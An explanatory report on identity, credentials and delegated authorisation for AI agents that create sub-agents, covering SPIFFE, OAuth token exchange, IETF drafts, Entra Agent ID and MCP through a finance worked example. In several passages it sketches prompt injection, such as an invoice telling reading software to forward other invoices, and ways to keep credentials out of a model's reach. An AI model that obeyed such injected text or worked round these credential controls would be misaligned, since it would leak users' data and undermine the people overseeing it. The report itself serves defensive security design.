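# Identity and Access Control for Software Agents That Create Other Agents

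## Access control for people and devices, and what changes when software creates software

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what with an organisation's data and machines. Its methods were developed for people, the devices they carry and the fixed programs that run in the background. Organisations now also give access to AI agents, which use a language model to choose their own steps towards a goal. Some of these agents start other agents to share the work. Each new agent needs its own identity and permissions, and usually no person is watching when it gets them.

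### The basic machinery

In an ordinary case with no AI, Maya, who works in a company's finance department, wants to open a supplier's invoice. She types her user name to claim an identity (identification), then enters a password and confirms the login on her phone so that the system can check the claim (authentication). The invoice store looks up whether she may read this file (authorisation) and logs her name, the file and the time (audit). Security engineers call Maya a principal, which means any person, device or program to which an organisation can assign permissions and attribute actions.

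The look-up needs some record of who may do what. The simplest is an access control list, which is attached to each file or folder and names the principals who may use it and how. If 30 finance employees need to read folders for 40 suppliers, an administrator has 1,200 entries to maintain. A role such as "invoice clerk" reduces this to 70, because she gives the role access to 40 folders and assigns 30 people to it. Roles are less precise, however, because every clerk can now read all 40 folders, including the ones she never works on. A third approach decides each request from attributes at the time it is made. For example, a rule might let anyone in finance read invoices from a closed quarter if the request comes from a company laptop. Such rules can be much finer than roles, but they depend on accurate data about departments, quarters and laptops.

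Two of the eight design principles in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) apply to all of these schemes. Least privilege means that every user and every program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. They drew two consequences from this that matter a good deal for agents. The system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and if it stores the results of earlier checks to save time, it must update them whenever permissions change.

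For a long time, many organisations did most of their checking at the edge of the network. A firewall kept outsiders out, and a machine behind it could reach many internal services with little further checking. Under a zero trust policy, being on the internal network does not entitle a user or device to anything. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to build such a system. One component evaluates each request for a resource, using the requester's identity, the condition of the device and other evidence, and grants access for that session only. Another component stands in front of the resource and lets the request through or blocks it. This suits agents in one respect, because it does not depend on a known employee sitting at a known desk. But the system still evaluates each request against a policy that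 somebody wrote in advance for principals they knew about.

### What existing practice takes for granted

Someone is responsible for every principal, at least officially. An employee has a manager and an entry in the personnel system. A laptop has an inventory number and a person who signed for it. A service account, which is an account for a program such as the nightly backup, has a team that requested it and is called when the backup fails.

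Principals also come and go slowly. Administrators talk about joiners, movers and leavers: a new hire gets accounts in the first week, an employee who transfers should exchange old permissions for new ones, and one who leaves loses all access. Even at this pace, people who change jobs tend to keep their old permissions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on identity for agents, lists this gradual build-up among the problems that identity specialists have fought for years.

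Finally, whoever assigns permissions has some idea of what the holder will do with them. For a service account the idea can be exact, because engineers can read the program before it runs. It is much looser for a person, because people improvise and no job description lists every file its holder will open. Employers make up for this by vetting people. Matt Caulfield, a vice president at the network company Cisco, lists the background check, the interview and the identity check at onboarding in VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), which Cisco sponsored. He says none of these exists for software: "We hire agents in minutes." Employees also work at human speed and can lose their jobs, which helps prevent some of the harm that permissions alone cannot.

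### Agents and sub-agents

In this report, an agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and tools until it finishes a task. The program sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, such as a search of the invoice store. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. The model never accesses the invoice store directly. The program makes every request with its own credentials, so access control has to apply to the program.

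An agent starts another agent by calling a tool, as it does for other actions. The model writes the new agent's instructions and may choose its tools, and the program launches a second loop with them. The new agent is a sub-agent, and the agent that created it is its parent. A sub-agent may also create sub-agents of its own.

Suppose Maya asks the company's coordinating agent to do her quarterly task of checking invoices from 40 suppliers and sending a summary to the outside auditor. For this one request, the coordinator creates 41 new principals: 40 reader agents, one for each supplier, and one mail agent to deliver the summary.

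The first difficulty is that Maya's request named a goal and left the steps open. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that different paths to one goal can touch different resources, use different services and have different effects outside the organisation. The coordinator could have the scanned invoices converted to text on the company's own machines, or it could send them to an outside service that does the job better. Either would satisfy Maya's request, but the outside service would receive the suppliers' bank details, and permission to read an invoice does not include permission to share it with another company. "Only the permissions the task needs" therefore has no fixed meaning until the coordinator has chosen a plan, and the coordinator may change that plan halfway through.

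It is hard to say who is accountable for the readers. Maya does not know how many there are, and the engineers who run the coordinator did not decide to create them. The coordinator did, but nobody can discipline a program. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that one agent may act for several principals within a single task, in which case there is no single person it works for. The joiner process does not help either, because a reader may exist for only three minutes, and a manager's approval would take many times longer.

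A shortcut is to let all 40 readers use Maya's login. According to NIST, giving agents personal credentials has quickly become common. This works, but it lets each reader reach everything Maya can: all 40 folders, her mailbox, and whatever else she has gained access to through her job. The log then shows Maya opening 40 files within seconds, with no way to tell which ones she opened herself.

Suppose each reader has its own identity and can open only its own supplier's folder. One of them finds an invoice that refers to a credit note filed under a sister company. A competent clerk would look for the note, but nobody decided whether the reader may do so, because nobody knew the note existed. An outsider also wrote the invoice, and could have included an instruction for any software that reads it to forward the other invoices to a certain address, an attack known as prompt injection. An ordinary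 accounting program would only store that line as data, but a language model receives it in the same stream of text as its instructions and may follow it.

The mail agent has the opposite problem, because every check on it can be correct while the result is wrong. It has permission to send mail, the auditor is an approved recipient, and it has never opened an invoice. But the summary it sends draws on 40 folders, and if one reader copied too much into its notes, the mail server's records would not show it. Zhou and Zhang state the general rule that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. Complete mediation is difficult here because one decision by the coordinator can affect several systems, each of which checks only its own part.

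Then the job ends, or Maya cancels it. When an employee resigns or is dismissed, the leaver process starts. Nothing comparable happens when a parent agent drops a plan, so a sub-agent can keep working on it.

### Why chains of microservices are easier

Much of this may be familiar to anyone who runs a large website. Companies commonly build such sites from microservices, small programs that each do one job and call each other over the network. A customer's order goes to an order service, which calls a payment service, which calls a fraud checker. This is a chain of programs acting for a person, much like Maya's. Cloud platforms also start and stop copies of these programs within seconds as traffic rises and falls, without a manager approving each change.

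Short-lived, automatically created software is not new, and engineers have ways to manage it. A workload, meaning any running piece of software that needs its own identity, can get a credential when it starts and lose it soon after. This is a reason for caution about the VentureBeat article's claim that the identity platforms most companies run were not built to issue identities, credentials and narrow permissions to software. The claim may be true of the systems that manage employees' logins, but NIST counts SPIFFE, an existing framework for giving identities to workloads, among the mechanisms that already address part of the problem for agents inside a company.

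Developers specify a microservice's calls in advance, but not an agent's. The developers of a payment service, for example, put its call to the fraud checker in the code. A reviewer can map all such calls before anything runs, and an administrator can turn the map into permissions, such as letting the payment service call the fraud checker but not the payroll database. When the platform starts a hundred more copies, each runs the same code and can safely get the same permissions. Zhou and Zhang write that conventional distributed systems have call graphs "fixed in code" and keep their control logic separate from untrusted data, whereas an agent workflow determines its sequence of calls at run time, from text that mixes instructions with outside material.

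Agents differ from ordinary services partly in degree. Ordinary services also branch on their inputs, and some load plug-ins that their original developers never saw. A company can also build agents that behave rather like microservices. Maya's employer could fix the procedure in code, so that the coordinator always creates one reader per supplier, every reader gets the same instructions and read access to one folder, and a model decides only the wording of the summary. Most of the old methods would then work, but the reader that found the credit note would have to stop and report it, and the company would lose some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent. Access control is harder when the parent writes the sub-agent's instructions and picks its tools on the spot, because there is then no template to review.

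### NIST's consultation

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. The NCCoE builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists largely of questions to industry, several of which closely fit Maya's case. Should the information that identifies an agent be fixed, or should it last only as long as a task? How can an organisation establish least privilege when it cannot fully predict, at deployment, which actions an agent will need? How should it handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, and tie the agent's identity to a human one when a person has to approve a step? Other questions are how agent designs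 differ from microservices and, when an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive the combination is and whether the user may see it.

Companies already use most of the standards under consideration. One is SCIM, which automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts across systems. It could keep accounts up to date for 40 readers, but it doesn't authenticate them or decide what they may open. Another, Next Generation Access Control, represents attribute-based policies as a graph of users, objects and attributes, and can change those policies in response to events.

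Booth and colleagues limit the project to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they reach. Later work may cover agents from untrusted outside sources, public-facing agents and agents that belong to individuals. Maya's coordinator is in scope, since everyday staff work is the first use case they suggest. If the auditor's firm ran its own agent to collect the summary, that agent would be out of scope. Booth and colleagues don't mention agents that create other agents in any of the questions, which is a more surprising gap. The readers are covered only by the general question about acting on behalf of someone else.

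The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk for November 2026. The project was still at the consultation stage that month. Its page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis, with a draft project description still to come. (The "SI" stands for "superintelligence", the term President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use in place of "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).) NIST has also begun a series of blog posts. In the August post, it said the next would cover principles for durable agent design, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three co-authors (2026), followed on October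 27. The government also has a practical interest in agent identity. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that it had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

In the August post, which draws on the public comments, NIST says that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them, but that many of the current problems are old ones: shared logins, keys that stay valid for too long, and roles that are too broad. NIST grants that agents make overly broad roles a worse problem, because they can try many routes to a goal, quickly and unpredictably. Some people found this view too reassuring, and one objected in the comments that permissions control how far an agent can reach but not what it does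 once it gets there. NIST's view fits the 40 readers better, since a separate identity and access to a single folder would remove most of the danger of running them on Maya's login. The objection applies to the mail agent, which needs permission to write to the auditor and could use that permission to send a disastrous summary as well as a good one.

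## Giving each agent an identity and a credential

To stop using Maya's login, each reader needs an identifier, which is a name that no other program shares, and a credential, which proves that the name is its own. Maya proves her identity with a password and her phone. A program has no phone, and an engineer would have to store its password in a file, where anyone who could read the file could pose as the program. Encrypting the file doesn't solve this, because the program would need another secret to decrypt it, and that secret would have to be stored too.

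### How a program gets a credential without a password

SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) removes the need for a stored password. The system that issues credentials checks where and how a program is running instead of requiring a secret from it. SPIFFE is a set of specifications, and SPIRE is software that implements them. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process step by step.

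Before Maya's coordinator runs, an administrator registers it with a central SPIRE server. The registration entry pairs an identifier with the properties a program must have to receive it, such as the user account it runs under or its location on disk. The identifier looks like a web address, with the name of the trust domain (the set of systems that rely on the same authority to issue identities) followed by a path such as /finance/coordinator.

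SPIRE then has to verify the machine's identity, a kind of check called attestation. Every machine runs a small helper program, which SPIRE's developers call an "agent" although it has nothing to do with AI. On Amazon's cloud, the helper typically fetches a document from Amazon that identifies the machine and sends it to the server, which checks it with Amazon. The server then gives the helper its own credential and a list of the programs that may run on that machine.

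When the coordinator starts, it requests a credential from the helper without presenting anything to identify itself. The helper checks with the operating system to find out which process made the call, then looks up that process's properties and compares them with the registered entries. If an entry matches, the helper gives the coordinator a private key and a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to the coordinator's identifier.

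The certificate expires soon afterwards, and SPIRE replaces it automatically. The default lifetime is one hour, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts both projects. The short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. An hour is longer than necessary for a reader that finishes in three minutes, since a key copied during its work would stay usable for 57 minutes after it finished. Administrators can set a shorter lifetime for each identity.

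### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

A certificate is safe to show to anyone because it is useless without the private key, but a bearer token works for whoever holds it. If a program writes a bearer token into a log by mistake, everyone with access to the log can use it until it expires. Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026) warn about such leaks in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, a draft from the WIMSE working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They prefer credentials that require proof of possession, where the caller shows that it holds a private key without sending it.

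Agents most commonly do this with mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption behind secure websites, and normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present one, and each proves during connection setup that it has the matching private key. Someone who had copied only a reader's certificate could not complete the setup.

However, many companies place a gateway between their programs, and the encrypted connection ends there. The invoice store then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the reader's. For this case, the WIMSE group is developing a proof token that travels with the request. The reader signs the token with its private key. The token names the intended recipient, expires quickly and carries a unique number so that the store can detect reuse. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to data, has a similar mechanism called DPoP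 (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). It ties an access token to a key, and the program has to sign a small proof with that key for every request. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, the group's document list, shows that the WIMSE specifications for mutual TLS, credentials and proof tokens were all still drafts in June 2026.

These measures protect against theft but not against manipulation. If an instruction hidden in an invoice causes a reader's model to ask for another file, the reader's program signs that request with its own key, and the proof is valid. The store still has to check whether this reader is allowed to have the file.

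### The AIMS draft

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors work for companies that include AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies these methods to AI agents and proposes no new protocols. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an insider's account of how the draft came about, explains that this is because the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a "standards gap".

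The draft treats an agent as a workload like any other. It calls the whole arrangement an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), in which each layer depends on those below. The lowest layer is the identifier, and every agent must have exactly one. The layers above it are, in order, the credential that ties the identifier to a key, the provisioning that delivers and renews the credential, authentication, authorisation, and monitoring that can lead to a change in access. Policy and compliance apply to every layer. The order matters in Maya's case because if two readers share an identifier, the invoice store cannot give them access to different folders, however good its authorisation rules are.

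Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. An API key is a long string that a service issues to a customer's software. It is a bearer token with extra drawbacks, since it usually stays valid for a long time, is hard to replace and does not identify the agent that uses it. API keys are still common. IAMDevBox, a website about identity management, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% used static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures count published code, including projects that hardly anyone runs, so they are a poor guide to what large companies do. But a developer who downloads an open-source tool server is about six times as likely to find an API key as OAuth.

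Agents also share keys for an organisational reason. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, points out that the person who creates an agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services the agent will use. As a result, all the agents in an installation end up sharing one credential. Maya and her coordinator both lack this authority.

Another AIMS rule, specific to AI, is that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials. This is possible because the program around the model makes the tool calls and can add the credential then. An injected instruction therefore can't make the model reveal the key, because the model doesn't have it. Yaron Sheffer asked for such a rule in a June review of the draft, and the July version includes it.

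The rule is harder to follow than it seems. Salowey and colleagues list files and environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) among the usual ways to deliver credentials. If an agent has a tool for running commands on its own machine, as many coding agents do, its model may be able to print those settings and read the key in the output. Engineers then have to keep the key in a separate process that the tool cannot access.

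The rule also prevents less than the draft suggests. Kasselman and colleagues write that it keeps the model from "using" the credentials, but a model that chooses the tool calls also determines what the program does with those credentials. Bu (2026), replying to Sheffer on the group's mailing list, proposed putting the credentials behind a component that can independently reject the model's requests. This would be an effective check only if someone has given the component rules to apply.

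The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft. The status page for the version by Kasselman and colleagues, last updated on September 9, 2026, lists the working-group document draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. In the July text, an agent may receive its task from another agent or call a tool that is itself an agent, but in both cases the second agent already exists. The July text has no rule for an agent that creates another, so it doesn't specify who requests the new agent's identifier, whether that identifier records the parent, or what happens to the child when the parent stops.

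### What counts as one agent

Applying the rule "exactly one identifier per agent" requires deciding what counts as one agent. Defining an agent by its model is the least useful option, because all 42 agents in Maya's job may use the same model, as may thousands of agents at other companies. Defining it by its configuration, meaning a set of instructions and tools such as "invoice reader", is better because it matches how people think about roles, and a reviewer can approve it in advance. But all 40 readers have the same configuration apart from the supplier's name, and they need access to different folders.

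The unit could also be the running copy. This suits SPIRE, which inspects processes, but processes do not correspond one-to-one with agents. If a reader crashes and the platform restarts it, one reader has had two running copies. A session, which is one continuous exchange with a user or another agent, would separate Maya's request from a colleague's even if the same coordinator handled both, but it would not separate the readers within her request. The task is the most natural unit for permissions, because least privilege refers to what a task needs. But tasks have no fixed boundaries, since the coordinator can split one in two or give a finished reader a second supplier.

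Under the WIMSE architecture (Salowey et al.), an identifier may stand for a logical workload, a service or a single running instance, and each trust domain sets its own policy. Recipients must interpret the identifier according to that policy. This is workable inside one company, but between companies the same kind of name in a log could refer to a single invoice reader that ran for three minutes or to every invoice reader that ever ran.

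The choice of unit matters when sub-agents share a process. The 40 readers spend much of their time waiting for the model's reply, so it is convenient to run them all inside the coordinator's process. When any of them requests a credential from SPIRE, the helper looks up the calling process and finds the same one each time. All 40 readers, the mail agent and the coordinator therefore get the same identity, and the invoice store cannot tell them apart.

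Starting each reader in its own process is not enough, because 40 copies of the same program running under the same user account still match the same registered entry. The engineers would have to give each copy some distinguishing property, such as a separate account, and register 40 entries. Software can register them through SPIRE's registration interface, but the engineers have to protect that software accordingly, because it can create identities.

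A reader agent and a mail agent may run the same program. They differ in the instructions and tools that the coordinator gave them at launch, which SPIRE's standard checks of accounts and file locations do not cover. The AIMS draft allows other evidence, including configuration and statements from the platform that launched the agent. Anyone who trusts an identity based on such evidence must also trust the launching software to have described the agent correctly.

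### Templates and instances in deployed systems

In SPIRE, a registered entry works as a template, and every process that matches it receives the same identifier. SPIRE has no separate object for an individual process unless an administrator creates an entry for it.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, an extension of Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins, uses separate objects for the template and the agent identities created from it. The template, called a blueprint, holds settings, policies and credentials for one kind of agent. A service uses the blueprint to create agent identities, which can have their own permissions and log entries. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent identity has no credentials of its own, so when an agent needs an access token, the software uses the blueprint's credential to obtain one in the agent identity's name.

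Microsoft also requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, an accountable business owner, when it is created. This partly fills the gap left by the missing manager, although a sponsor responsible for hundreds of identities may know little about any of them. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) would include the owner in the credential and have the owner sign each request for one. If Maya were the owner, she would have to sign 41 times for her invoice check. The paper also allows an automated policy to act as the owner, which is practical, but then a person has approved only the policy, not the individual agents.

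Microsoft describes temporary identities for systems like Maya's. The coordinator creates one when it needs a helper, the identity receives permissions through the blueprint, and the coordinator deletes it when the session ends. Microsoft warns that creating identities during a job causes unpredictable delays. It also advises against separate identities for extra copies of the same agent, for sessions, or for each document or meeting at high volume. In those cases, it recommends using a shared identity and telling interactions apart with a session number inside the application.

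The 40 readers could be treated as extra copies of one agent or as separate agents. They run the same code, which suggests one identity. But Microsoft also recommends separate identities where agents need different permissions, giving the example of an audit agent with one instance per department. Elsewhere in the documentation, Microsoft tells developers to provide "a unique identity per agent instance", which is hard to reconcile with its advice on copies unless "instance" has a narrower meaning there. Whether the readers need different permissions seems a better test than whether they run the same code. If two readers need different access to the invoice store, the store can't distinguish them by a session number that only the application can interpret. Readers that share a folder could share an identity, with a task number in the log.

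However, agents with separate identities can still be compromised together. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as every agent identity created from it, even in other organisations that use the same blueprint. Forty readers created from one blueprint, with one folder each, would look well contained in the permission records, but one stolen blueprint credential would open all 40 folders. Microsoft advises using one blueprint for each group of agents that an attacker would probably compromise together anyway, such as those that share a machine, secrets and a network.

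Separate identities still help against prompt injection. If the program fixes which identity each reader uses and keeps the blueprint's credential away from the models, a malicious invoice can misdirect one reader, but that reader's identity still gives it access to only one folder. An attacker who takes over the program itself gets the blueprint's credential and, with it, every reader's access.

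### When sub-agents create sub-agents

Maya's job has only one generation of sub-agents. If every agent creates five others, and this continues for four generations, the total including the first agent is:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

The last generation makes up 80% of them. A fifth generation would bring the total to 3,906. With four generations but six children per agent instead of five, the total would be 1,555. Small changes in how freely agents delegate can therefore greatly change the number of identities.

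Signing 781 certificates takes a computer very little time, but limits on the number of identities and delays in creating them are bigger problems. According to Datadog Security Labs, a Microsoft blueprint can have at most 250 agent identities in one organisation. The first agent and three generations would fit, at 156 identities, but adding the fourth generation would require at least four blueprints. Even Maya's job could exceed the limit if seven employees ran it at the same time, because their sub-agents would need 287 identities. The delays in creating identities also add up from one generation to the next, because an agent has to be running before it can create another.

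In his review of the AIMS draft, Sheffer noted that it covered issuing and renewing credentials but not removing them, and that investigators must be able to look up an identifier after its agent is gone. The July version still covers only issuing and renewing. Maya's quarterly check would leave records of 164 sub-agent identifiers a year, which are easy to store. A job that created 780 sub-agents every working day would leave about 195,000 a year, nearly all for short-lived programs that no person had heard of.

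Under Carleton's proposal, an early personal draft by an Anthropic employee, all 781 agents could start work without anyone registering each one with every service. An administrator configures each service once to trust statements signed by the company's agent platform. The platform gives each new agent an identifier that it never reuses, and signs a short statement containing that identifier and properties such as the agent's group. The service's authorisation server must accept an identifier it has no record of if the trusted platform signed the statement. The administrator's rules determine which permissions the agent gets from those properties.

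The scheme makes the service depend on the platform for everything it knows about an agent, so an attacker who controlled the platform's signing key could invent any number of agents. The signed statement is also a bearer token for now, with proof of possession left as an open item. Carleton designed the scheme for agents that may last for weeks or months and act on their own behalf, whereas Maya's readers last for minutes and act for her.

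## Acting for a person without posing as that person

A reader can use its own identity to show the invoice store which program is making a request. The store also needs a reason to grant the request, which here is that Maya may read these invoices and has asked for the check. The reader therefore has to present evidence of her authority. The crudest evidence is her own login. An agent that uses it impersonates her, so services cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, she gives the agent part of her authority, and services can identify both of them.

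### Posing as Maya

Maya can hand over her login in several ways. She can type her password into the agent's chat window. If the company also requires confirmation from her phone, she can log in herself and give the agent her session cookie, a short string her browser stores so that she doesn't have to log in again for every page. Or she can run the agent on her laptop under her own user account, where it can open her files and use any program she has already logged in to.

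NIST's August post treats the laptop case as a separate problem. Many developers like to run agents locally because it is convenient, but the company then loses non-repudiation, the ability to show that a particular person took an action and cannot credibly deny it. NIST names financial transactions and health records as areas that depend on it. Suppose a supplier's bank details change during the invoice check and the change is logged under Maya's name. The log doesn't show whether she or the agent made the change, so she can't clear herself if the agent did it, and she can blame the agent if she did it herself.

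NIST expects people to keep sharing credentials with consumer agents until the secure method is also easy. Companies can use OAuth and SPIFFE instead, but these standards only help if the service offers an API. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes agents that operate a website by clicking through its pages as a person would. These agents bypass the API's controls, and the website can hardly distinguish their clicks from the user's.

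### "Speaks for" and Kerberos

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), by Butler Lampson, Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows and Edward Wobber, gives a precise account of this problem. It builds a logic of access control around one relation, "speaks for". Principal A speaks for principal B if anyone who receives a statement from A may treat it as B's. Maya's signing key speaks for her because a message signed with it counts as hers. If she gives the coordinator her password, the coordinator also speaks for her, on every subject.

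Lampson and his colleagues also described compound principals, which combine simpler ones. "The coordinator quoting Maya" is the coordinator passing on what it claims Maya wants, with no evidence that she agreed. "The coordinator for Maya" is the coordinator acting under authority she has delegated. An access control list can have a separate entry for "the coordinator for Maya", so the invoice store could let Maya read and delete invoices but let the coordinator acting for her only read them.

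Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed and Microsoft adopted for Windows networks, shows the danger of delegation without limits. A user who logs in gets a main ticket, which her computer exchanges for tickets to individual services. Sometimes one service has to call another for her, as when a web server fetches records from a database. Windows 2000 handled this by giving the web server a forwarded copy of her main ticket, which let the server get tickets in her name for any service on the network. An attacker who took over the server could collect the main ticket of everyone who connected to it, and a single administrator's ticket could be enough to give the attacker control of the whole network.

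This is now called unconstrained delegation. Windows Server 2003 added a constrained form, in which an administrator lists the services that the web server may contact for its users and the central ticket server refuses all others. This greatly reduces the damage from a takeover. But the tickets are still in the user's name, so a database that logs only the ticket's user will record Maya and not the web server. Maya's company therefore needs to make agents visible as well as limit what they can reach.

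### How Maya approves access under OAuth

OAuth grew out of a similar need on the web. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that needs to read a user's itinerary from an airline. With OAuth, the user can approve access to the itinerary alone instead of giving the calendar service her airline password.

OAuth involves three programs. In Maya's case, the coordinator is the client, which wants access. The invoice store is the resource server, which holds the data. The authorisation server decides on requests and issues access tokens, short pieces of data that show the store what their holder may do. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the following procedure when a person delegates to an agent:

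1. The coordinator sends Maya's browser to the authorisation server with a request that names the coordinator and the scope, meaning the set of permissions it wants.
2. Maya logs in there, so the coordinator never sees her password, and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the coordinator with a code.
4. The coordinator presents the code to the authorisation server, proves its own identity with a credential such as its SPIFFE certificate, and gets an access token.
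5. The coordinator attaches the token to its requests. The invoice store checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, whether it is meant for this store and whether its scope covers the request.

The code keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might intercept it. To make a stolen code useless, the coordinator generates a secret before step 1 and sends only a hash of it with the request. In step 4 it has to reveal the secret itself, which a thief who has only the code can't do. This technique is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).

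Plain OAuth can already name both parties, because the token can carry Maya's identifier in a field called "sub", for subject, and the coordinator's in one called "client_id". *AI Identity* (2026) argues that applying OAuth to agents without modification forces them either to replay the user's token or to use overly broad API keys. That claim is too strong for a coordinator with its own entry at the authorisation server. It is closer to the truth for an application that registers once and runs hundreds of agents, since they all share one client_id. McGuinness says in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that client_id identifies the registered software and that another field should identify whoever is acting.

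### A token that names both

That other field is "act", for actor. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard, define it along with a way to trade one token for another. The coordinator sends the authorisation server a token that represents Maya and a second token that represents itself. The server validates both and can issue a new one with contents like these:

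```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "invoice-store",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "finance-coordinator" },
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1799143200
}
```

The authorisation server (iss) issued this token for use at the invoice store (aud). It lets the coordinator, acting for Maya, read invoices until 10:00 UTC on January 5, 2027. The "exp" field gives this time in seconds since the start of 1970. The server normally signs the token, so the coordinator cannot change "read" to "delete". In the terms of Lampson and his colleagues, the token describes "the coordinator for Maya", and the authorisation server certifies the delegation.

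The standard also permits impersonation. If the coordinator sends only Maya's token, the new token names only Maya. Even if the coordinator also sends its own token, the authorisation server may leave the actor out. A server that supports token exchange therefore doesn't guarantee that agents appear in the logs. Even when the token does name the agent, an older invoice store that reads "sub" and ignores "act" will treat the request as Maya's own.

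Jones and colleagues also define a field called "may_act", which names a party that may act for the token's subject. If Maya's original token names the coordinator there, the authorisation server can reject any other program that tries to exchange it. The server should also make the program prove its identity before an exchange. Jones and colleagues leave this to whoever runs the server, but warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

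### Whose permissions count

Once the store knows both names, it needs a rule for combining their permissions. The safest is to allow only what both may do, within the limits of the token:

allowed = Maya's permissions ∩ the coordinator's permissions ∩ the token's scope

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, the items the sets have in common. Suppose Maya may read 40 supplier folders and her team's payroll folder. The coordinator serves the whole finance department, so the company lets it read all 300 supplier folders but no payroll. When it acts for Maya, it can read only her 40 supplier folders. The coordinator lacks permission for the payroll folder, and Maya lacks permission for the other 260 supplier folders, so all of those are off limits.

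The store has to check both Maya's permissions and the coordinator's. If it checked only Maya's, a manipulated coordinator could read her team's payroll. If it checked only the coordinator's, a trainee with access to five folders could get a summary of the other 295. In the second case, the coordinator would be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own greater authority for someone who lacks it. Kasselman and colleagues require resource servers to use both identifiers when they decide on access, but don't specify how to combine them, so a company has to write its own rules to allow only what both sets of permissions allow.

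In other designs, the agent has its own rights instead of using a person's. It authenticates with its own credential and gets a token in its own name. This suits a nightly search for duplicate invoices, which no particular person requests and which should continue after Maya leaves the company. The difficulty is that people with different permissions may read the results. South's white paper recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output. Applied strictly, this would limit an agent that posts in a channel with ten employees to what all ten may see, which could be very little. According to South, no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way.

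The intersection can also be too narrow. The coordinator might need to compare suppliers' bank accounts with a list of suspected fraudsters that Maya isn't allowed to read, and the intersection rule would prevent this. The company could instead run a small checking service that has its own access to the list and answers only "match" or "no match". The company would then have to decide how much those answers may reveal, since an employee could learn much of the list by checking one account after another.

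The rule also sets only an upper limit on access. Maya and the coordinator may both have access to invoices from five years ago, which a check of last quarter doesn't need. Only a narrower scope would stop the coordinator from reading them.

### OAuth in MCP, and why tools should not forward tokens

Many agents now encounter OAuth through the Model Context Protocol. Its software development kits get more than 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The protocol's first version had no authentication. The revision of July 28, 2026 has detailed rules for it, although Tabata (2026) stresses in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that they clarify established OAuth practice and add no fundamentally new concepts.

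In MCP, an agent's software includes a client, which connects to servers that offer tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out what happens when a client first calls a protected server. The server rejects the call and tells the client where to find a description of the server that lists the authorisation server it relies on. The rejection may also name the permissions the call needs. The client then goes through the OAuth steps to get a token, and must name the MCP server as the token's destination. The server must reject any token meant for another service.

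These rules don't cover every MCP tool. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's machine and exchanges data directly with the client takes its credentials from the machine's environment, so a tool that supports MCP may not use OAuth at all. The rules for extra permissions also conflict with least privilege. If the coordinator needs to correct one invoice, the server can refuse the attempt and name the missing permission. The client should then request a new token that covers this permission and all those it requested earlier. This keeps the coordinator from losing access halfway through the job, but its tokens accumulate permissions, and it can still write after correcting the invoice.

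The destination check matters most when a tool depends on another service. Suppose the company's invoice tool is an MCP server that keeps its files in a separate storage service. The MCP specification forbids the tool from fetching a file by forwarding the token it got from the coordinator, though that would be the easiest way. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this token passthrough.

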